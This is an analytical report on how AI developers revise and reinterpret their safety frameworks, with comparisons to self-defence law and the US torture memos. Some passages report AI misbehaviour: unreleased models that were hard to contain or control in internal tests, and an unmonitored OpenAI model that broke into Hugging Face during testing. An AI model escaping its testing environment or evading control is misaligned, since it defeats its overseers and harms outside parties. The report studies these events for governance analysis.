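Anthropic's later statements count against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid the threshold. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had determined that "we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model,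 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI also faced a dispute over a policy whose wording had not changed. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and had treated it as the first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required additional safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. Misalignment here means the danger that the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore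 also broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the additional safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by themselves for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have long-range autonomy and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led a ranking for completing long tasks without help.

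OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the framework's purpose, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of what it is doing after an hour is less likely to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI relied on a condition that its critics did not find in the text, and explained it only when it had a model to release. The release was a breach if The Midas Project was right about the wording, but if others come to accept OpenAI's reading, the framework will require less than many readers had thought, without any change to the clause.

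The two cases also involved different uncertainties. Anthropic knew how its threshold was defined but could not tell whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI had decided to treat its model as having crossed a threshold, and the dispute was over what it then had to do. A company can therefore have trouble determining whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met or what the commitment then requires, and better tests would help only with the first problem.

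### What happens if a rival goes first

Before Version 3.0, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework had already made a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

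In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned more vaguely that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might fall below the threshold because a competitor's product already made the same catastrophe possible.

From version 2.0, Anthropic's RSP had a similar clause in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for sixteen months before version 3.0, though few people who cited the promise mentioned the footnote.

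The older clauses and version 3.0 treat uncertainty differently. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards apply unless the company can confirm that a rival has behaved worse. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so they will seldom have this evidence. Without it, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic can continue development.

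### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic's main defence is that the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over rivals and governments. Amodei has long argued that a careful leading company can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then tended to become more interested in the practice.

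Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The company had hoped to work with governments on safeguards this demanding by the time its models reached the higher levels. But governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

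Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, so it could have kept its promise to pause and set requirements for those levels that it already met. It said it had considered this and that it "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Outsiders might have taken years to notice that the promise no longer required anything. The best argument in the company's favour is that it rewrote the policy openly instead, which let critics see what it had given up.

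Critics can reply that people had relied on the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, summarises the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level. Most readers understood it that way, which helped the company when it recruited staff and advised lawmakers. The competitive pressure was also foreseen. When METR proposed such policies in 2023, it discussed reckless rivals and suggested a narrow exception for them. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, and a company that withdraws the promise at that point has given little more than a forecast of its own behaviour.

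The timing supports this criticism. Anthropic announced on 10 February that it could barely rule out one of its AI research thresholds, and it replaced the policy on 24 February. It said that it wanted to restructure the RSP "before we reach these higher levels". The company withdrew its promise because it expected careless companies to overtake a careful one that stopped, though it admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen".

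The competition argument also doesn't require a change this large. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and allowed itself to continue if it showed publicly that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Its own footnote already came close to this. Such a clause would have protected it against careless rivals and required it to produce evidence each time it continued. Anthropic might answer that it can rarely get such evidence, and that a company that pauses to look for it will already have fallen behind. That is a real drawback, but it is also a reason to doubt the duty that version 3.0 retains, which depends on equally scarce evidence about competitors.

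Version 3.0 has mixed results on the test of whether a change reflects learning or hollowing out. It does well on openness, because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. It does less well at preserving the policy's purpose. METR wanted such policies to keep safeguards ahead of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic now treats this as a goal for the industry that it may not meet itself. The new policy requires the company to publish more but constrains it less when it decides whether to build the next model. Whether the world is safer as a result depends on what rivals would have done during a pause, which is unknown because nobody has tried one for long enough.

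### What the policies required in late 2026

In November 2026, events came close to the situation the first RSP was written for. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous, but neither company denied the account in the replies Mills reports.

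OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This addresses only part of the problem, because a company can also use a dangerous model internally, for instance to write the code for its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged this, saying "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back, and had already delayed training one model to improve security.

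Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its 10 November statement that it had met the AI research threshold would have raised the question of whether it had to stop. Under version 3.4, it almost certainly did not have to. Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead, but Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It must also delay if all its rivals can show that their models are safe, but the accounts from inside OpenAI make that doubtful.

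The current policy does require Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public. It is less clear whether the November statement also triggers outside review of the next Risk Report. Outside review is required for "highly capable" models, but Anthropic has said that it met the threshold because of its expected progress, without naming a model that crossed it, so the company could reasonably read the clause either way.

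Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights and improve alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

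These measures went beyond anything in version 3.4, which supports the company's claim that it will act cautiously without a binding promise. They may also have harmed the company less than the arguments for version 3.0 suggest, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. In the same essay, Amodei called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

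Under the 2023 policy, the length of a pause was supposed to depend on the state of the safeguards, but now Anthropic's leaders decide it. Nolan reports that they may extend the delay if they are not satisfied with the company's progress by January. If they instead start training with the work unfinished, they will not breach the policy as long as they publish the reports it requires.

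## How much do safety frameworks change, and can an outsider tell?

Anthropic's published account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is more than 14,000 words long, but a reader who relied on it would have missed many of the changes. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked each change against what the company had told its readers. Zhu found the same problem at all six companies that had published accounts of their revisions.

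### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu set out to collect every public version of the safety frameworks that twelve developers have published. Five developers had published only one version, so he traced commitments through the other seven developers' frameworks, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He had 710 commitments to code, counting each commitment once for every pair in which it appeared.

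He counted any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "we must" to "we may". For each one, he recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document, or introduced it. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, he counted the commitment as weakened. He ignored rewording and treated a change as material only if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

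Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change. The account could be a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy. Three changes show how he coded the answers:

- **Announced:** Meta's changelog records that its measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. It did not mention that it would now discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six.
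- **Silent:** OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

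Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The strict rate counts a change that the company mentioned only vaguely as silent, and the lenient rate counts it as announced. In Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, Zhu found 86 material changes: 28 announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause. But it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

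### What the comparison found

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
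| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those accounts did not mention 64 per cent of the material changes on the strict reading, or 30 per cent on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them.

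Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to miss less, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. A marked-up copy, or redline, does much better because it shows every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found all five material changes in it, but only three clearly announced in the changelog and version history. Readers still have to work out which edits in a redline matter.

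Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of changes.

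Some companies also replaced a file without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also called version 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement omitted "match or". People who downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart could therefore have copies with different commitments.

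Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Three revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened: Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2, and xAI's revision of December 2025, which strengthened three and weakened one.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48 per cent. Zhu gave every change the same weight, so losing a promise to pause counts as much as losing one item from a list of tests. Neither figure therefore shows whether the frameworks became less protective overall.

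Companies were also less likely to say plainly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one, though they at least alluded to both kinds of change about equally often. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent.

### How a threshold lost its number

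Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model crossed it if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, published that September, dropped the 2x example and replaced the dates with "historical rates". When it announced version 3.0, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

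With the old wording, an outsider could estimate the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and check whether it had since doubled. A company whose research had sped up by 50% could now argue about whether that was "substantial" and which years counted as "historical". Doubling was only an example even in version 2.0, so Google DeepMind could already have defended a different figure, but it would have had to explain why it was departing from its own example.

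In the same sentence, the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers a model that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, a model that could speed up research no longer crosses the threshold until someone uses it for that.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first pass and the later checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu published his data and the wording behind each decision, so others can repeat the work with human coders.

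Two of these models coded a sample of fifty commitments as a check. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the usual convention, a score below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

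The lenient rate is especially sensitive to such judgements. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, it fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments gives a strict rate of 49 per cent and a lenient rate of 20. In all these counts, companies leave much of what they change unexplained, but the exact percentages depend on how the changes are judged and counted.

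Tracing commitments one by one can also exaggerate a loss. Anthropic's first policy promised to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind. In version 2.0, published sixteen months before version 3.0, the matching passage promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu codes this change as a silent weakening, and the new wording was weaker. But a different passage in version 2.2 still promised to pause training if the required security was not ready, so the company had narrowed the promise but not dropped it.

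There is also no comparable figure for other industries, so banks or drug companies might leave as many changes unexplained when they revise their policies, or far fewer. The rates don't show why companies left changes out, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

### Why weakenings are harder to spot

Zhu tests his results against two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is Vaughan's structural secrecy, under which whoever writes the changelog will miss some of the changes made by specialists elsewhere in the company. This fits the finding that companies only partly announced a third of material changes. The people who led a revision may remember that they made the safeguards "less prescriptive" without remembering every commitment this affected. But structural secrecy gives no reason to expect changelog writers to miss weakenings more often than strengthenings.

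Zhu concludes that decoupling, in which an organisation's public display separates from its actual work, fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings. Decoupling does give a reason for the difference, since an organisation that wants outside approval will describe its improvements more clearly than its retreats. But the fit is looser than his conclusion suggests. He compared documents with other documents and did not observe anyone's work, so he could not show decoupling in its full sense. He also acknowledges that the people who write changelogs may simply be proudest of what they added. And the pattern was reversed in Anthropic's first revision, when 60 per cent of strengthenings were silent, compared with 45 per cent of weakenings.

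### Scoring what the frameworks promise

A company can describe every change accurately and still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the same twelve companies had committed to. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who oversees its decisions. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and scored "we may consider" lower than "we will".

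Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 16. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since the other industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was not due to a lack of known methods.

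The weakest areas included defining how much risk a company would accept, a standard on which everything else depends. Every company scored below 25 per cent for doing this in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what would count. A company can change how it interprets such words without outsiders being able to show that it has.

The scores measure what a framework contains, not whether it works. A company could earn a high mark for setting a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

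Stelling and colleagues also found some evidence about conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, left those thresholds out.

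Many of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which the study scored, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also published newer versions of theirs. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

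In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights and share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

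The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. Security for model weights was the weakest area. The study gives the average for this area as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another, because it gives Palantir no credit in one and full marks in the other. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero in this area.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

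The researchers also had to decide what the vaguest promises meant, such as one to "protect children". They credited Meta for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76 per cent of their initial answers, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. If trained readers with the same evidence disagree this often, a company can easily choose an interpretation that its conduct satisfies.

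President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments. The companies had said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California's law arguably covers some of those issues, so it is less clear how much of the original promise still applies. Because the wording of the commitments hasn't changed, Wang and colleagues could ask their 30 questions again to see whether companies now publish more or less evidence. This would show how disclosure has changed, though what companies do may have changed differently.

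### What these studies cannot see

None of the three studies can detect drift in how a company applies an unchanged text. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it is "sufficiently far" from being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Its test has a danger line at 100 points. In January, managers decide that a model scoring 40 is sufficiently far from the line. In June they approve one scoring 65, and in December one scoring 85.

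The margin has shrunk from 60 points to 15, but someone using Zhu's method would find no changes. Stelling and colleagues would give the framework the same score in December as in January, and Wang and colleagues would credit the company each time it published its test results. An outside compliance review might miss the problem too. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the managers had written every required report without asking whether a 15-point margin was still enough.

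The managers might also be right, because a more accurate test can justify a smaller margin. To distinguish learning from drift, an investigator would need a dated record of each decision, including the test results, the margin, the reasons and any objections from staff. Published results could show that the margin shrank, but usually not why.

Even a full record would leave some doubt about whether the standard had changed, because the models and tests change along with the people who judge them. The company could reduce this doubt by giving its current reviewers old cases, including some that earlier reviewers had rejected, with the dates and decisions removed. If they approved models that their predecessors had rejected on the same evidence, the standard would have changed, and the company would have to show that it had learned something that justified the change. No developer is known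 to have published such an exercise.

Records of exemptions, overruled objections and staff complaints would also help. For example, Anthropic has let employees anonymously report possible violations of its policy. A fall in such reports could mean that staff were following the policy better or had stopped counting certain conduct as a violation, so an investigator would have to compare the reports with the decisions made at the time.

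Without routine records, outsiders may learn how a company works only after an accident. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This may have been a misjudgment rather than a change in how OpenAI understood its duties, but a regular list of which training and test runs the company monitored would have revealed the gap before the break-in.

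Outsiders rarely have access to such records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are limited and that no standardised external audits exist. California's law could produce more evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can then check. To detect drift, officials would need comparable records for successive models, because a single inspection would not show whether a company used to interpret its promise more strictly.

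## How far does the comparison with self-defence hold?

Companies leave few records of how they apply their safety frameworks, whereas letters, votes and judgments document governments' claims of self-defence. The comparison is still useful because in both areas a powerful actor applies a general phrase to conduct that its drafters had not considered. The table sets out the main features, using the US directive for military AI.

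| Feature | Self-defence (UN Charter) | Human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | A treaty that binds 193 states | Policy that binds only the Department of Defense | A voluntary promise, though California law requires large developers to follow theirs |
| Who interprets it first | The state that uses force | The Department | The company |
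| Who can answer | Other states, the Security Council unless a permanent member vetoes, and sometimes the International Court of Justice | Congress, if it knows enough | Staff, customers, critics and California officials |
| Duty to give reasons | Yes, in a report to the Council | None in public | In California, for material revisions but not for new readings |
| Cost of changing the text | Ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council | A decision within the executive branch | A decision by the company's leaders |
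| Speed | Readings shift over decades | One reissue in ten years, then an order in 2026 to rewrite it in 90 days | Eight revisions in 21 months at Anthropic |
| Visibility of the practice | Attacks are public, but the intelligence behind them often is not | Mostly secret | Releases are public, but internal use mostly is not |

### Where the cases are alike

A few actors do most of the reinterpreting. The United States and Israel account for most targeted killings, and only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks. Bode cites the view that only the United States has the intelligence and logistics to target individuals "from half a planet away". But at least 89 states operate air defence systems with automated or autonomous features. Brief human supervision of weapons is therefore far more widespread than targeted killing, although governments have argued about it much less.

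In both cases, actors can also stretch the permitted category to cover what they want to do, without asking for an exception. A government that wants to bomb smugglers calls the bombing self-defence, an army that wants faster approvals can call them appropriate, and an agency that wants to analyse data it has bought can call the analysis lawful. But the Charter mentions an "armed attack", so lawyers could object that shipping drugs is not one. The directive has no similar condition that critics could cite against a 20-second target review.

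New technology plays a less consistent part. Bode argues that drones made targeted killing seem appropriate because they appeared to allow precise strikes without risk to the attacker's troops. She also quotes the opposing view, that "politics rather than technology" drove the rise of both, and accepts that drones had been available for some time before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The history of self-defence supports that view, since Israel needed no new weapon in the 1970s to claim a right to attack armed groups in Lebanon. Technology matters more directly for AI commitments, because nobody had to decide how close a model could safely come to helping with a biological weapon until models could provide a good deal of information about viruses.

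The comparison is weakest on the question of silence. Other states know about targeted killings, so lawyers can argue over whether their silence is consent. Lawyers can't make that argument about hidden targeting routines, because other states don't know about them. A company's customers and rivals can't acquiesce in the legal sense either, since they are not parties to its policy, but if they say nothing, the company can adopt a looser reading without consequences.

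### What the differences predict

Amending the Charter would take 129 ratifications, so a government that wants more freedom has to argue that the existing words already allow it. But a company can change its AI principles by approving a new text. If the difficulty of amendment matters, we would expect companies to rewrite their principles where states would reinterpret the Charter.

The record mostly fits this pattern. The words of Article 51 have not changed since 1945, while Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its policy and OpenAI and Google have dropped their broadest bans on military work. But OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by relying on a disputed reading of an unchanged clause. Even an easy revision takes time, and a company with a finished model may want to settle the question that week. Revisions are also easier to detect than unannounced changes in interpretation,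 so researchers will find more of them.

The US directive fits less well. The Department can rewrite it without asking Congress, yet it has kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. Officials probably kept the phrase because it allows so much that they would gain little by changing it. In 2023, they instead added exemptions from the senior review. The prediction should therefore be only that an actor that can easily change its text will revise the parts that restrict it and leave the vague parts alone.

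People are likely to object sooner to practices they can easily see. Members of the Security Council were disputing the attack on Iran on the day it began. The practice of human control changes through consoles, manuals and training, which are less visible to outsiders, so they are likely to object late, often after an accident. The Navy redesigned its displays after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework after its model broke into Hugging Face. These cases only weakly support the prediction, because so much of the evidence comes from accidents.

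Bode says hidden routines could gradually change how states understand the core provisions of the law of war, or could run alongside the law, leaving it intact on paper but less important. The second seems closer to what has happened so far, since armies and manufacturers still insist in public that a person decides whom to attack.

Companies can pull back from a looser reading even without case law to constrain them. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause in its Pentagon contract within three days of signing, amid a public backlash. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run that its policy almost certainly allowed. Public pressure can work much faster than the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2003 on American attacks from 1987 and 1988. But it leaves no precedent, so OpenAI's amendment does not bind the next company. Lawyers still cite the Nicaragua judgment forty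 years later, although it has not stopped governments from claiming a wider right of self-defence.

States also set precedents that others can use, so the United States and Israel have a reason not to propose a general right that Iran could claim too. Companies have the opposite incentive. When one developer loosens its safeguards, its rivals gain an argument for loosening theirs, so their frameworks should tend to weaken together. By April 2025, four leading developers had made some of their safeguards or thresholds depend on competitors, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework went further. However, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use after OpenAI had accepted weaker ones, and a few of the revisions that Zhu compared strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

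### A secret reading of "severe"

The US government's reading of its law on torture tests these conclusions, because officials narrowed a general word in secret and later lost the argument. The law makes it a crime to torture someone outside the United States. It defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause "severe" pain or suffering, but does not define "severe".

In August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, sent the White House an opinion titled *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*. The opinion equated severe physical pain with the pain of serious injuries "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The lawyers took this from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain as one sign that a patient may need emergency care. Under such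 a law, a patient with terrible stomach pain could qualify for care even if the organs turned out to be healthy. The lawyers turned a possible symptom of organ damage into a requirement that the pain be as bad as the pain of organ failure.

They added that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain would still, in theory, lack the required intent if pain was not his objective, though they admitted that a jury would probably infer that intent. They also argued that prosecuting him might infringe the president's power to conduct war, and that necessity or self-defence might justify his actions. This change was more sudden than most interpretive drift, but it similarly left the words of the law the same while officials took them to forbid much less.

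The opinion leaked to the press in June 2004, and the Justice Department announced its withdrawal that month. In December, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004) rejected the comparison with organ failure and dropped the argument about presidential power. But in a footnote, the lawyers wrote that they had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of the conclusions would change. The office had corrected its definition in public without withdrawing its approval of any technique.

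### Congress and the Supreme Court respond

*Interrogation of Detainees* (Garcia, 2009), a Congressional Research Service review, explains two limits set by the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005. The military could use only the interrogation techniques listed in the Army Field Manual, and no agency, including the CIA, could use "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment. The act defined such treatment as what the US Constitution prohibits, and that can depend on whether the conduct "shocks the conscience" in the circumstances.

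Senator Richard Durbin, a co-sponsor, told the Senate that the act clearly prohibited waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. But according to press reports that Garcia cites, the Justice Department had secretly concluded that the act allowed the CIA to use it, at least on suspects with crucial information about a future attack. The Army's new manual, issued in 2006, banned waterboarding by name. The military's fixed list therefore still ruled out waterboarding, while officials reportedly interpreted the general standard that applied to the CIA to allow it in some cases.

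The form of the two limits may not explain the whole difference. The Pentagon had already withdrawn most of its own harsher techniques in early 2003 after criticism within the military, so the armed forces were probably more willing to comply.

In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), the Supreme Court held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. The article bans cruel and degrading treatment, and violating it was then a US crime. Within months, Congress limited the crime to specified violations and let the president interpret the rest of the article. In July 2007, President George W. Bush issued an order on the CIA's programme. The order banned cruelty in general terms but did not address waterboarding or sleep deprivation. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the secret opinions of these years as an effort to justify "a predetermined and illegal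 result". Congress later passed a bill that would have held the CIA to the Field Manual, but Bush vetoed it in March 2008.

The policy ended with a change of government. In *Executive Order 13491* (2009), issued two days after he took office, President Barack Obama limited all agencies to the methods in the Field Manual when they questioned prisoners in armed conflicts, though law enforcement agencies could still use other non-coercive methods. He also ordered the CIA to close its detention sites and barred interrogators from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, unless the Attorney General provided further guidance.

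### What reversed the reading, and for how long

The new president did most to reverse the policy, but earlier events made this easier. The leak gave critics a document to attack, the act of 2005 limited the military to a fixed list of interrogation techniques, and a Supreme Court ruling exposed interrogators to a risk of prosecution. None of these explains why waterboarding stopped. The CIA's director testified in 2008 that the agency had used it on three men and had not used it since 2003, before the leak.

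Any later president could have revoked Obama's executive order. In 2015, the Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment to make the Field Manual the single standard for the whole government, according to the Center for Victims of Torture's *McCain-Feinstein Anti-Torture Amendment* (2015). A slightly modified version became law that November as part of *Public Law 114–92* (2015) and remains in the U.S. Code. A president who wanted to bring back the CIA's methods would now have to change the statute, rewrite the manual or reinterpret either one.

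The manual is the weaker point because the statute also accepts "any similar successor" to it. Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn* reports that campaigners feared a future administration could find loopholes in the manual, though they knew of no current abuse.

The officials involved faced few consequences. A Justice Department ethics review concluded that the lawyers who wrote the 2002 opinion had shown "poor judgement" (ACLU, *OPR Report Finally Released*). Orpett (2026), in *9/11's Legacy of Torture*, argues that the United States still has not confronted the law that enabled the programme. The courts are still dealing with the programme's prisoners. In October 2026, a military judge threw out the confessions of Mustafa al-Hawsawi, a defendant in the 9/11 case whom the CIA had held (Rosenberg, *Guantanamo Dispatch*, 2026).

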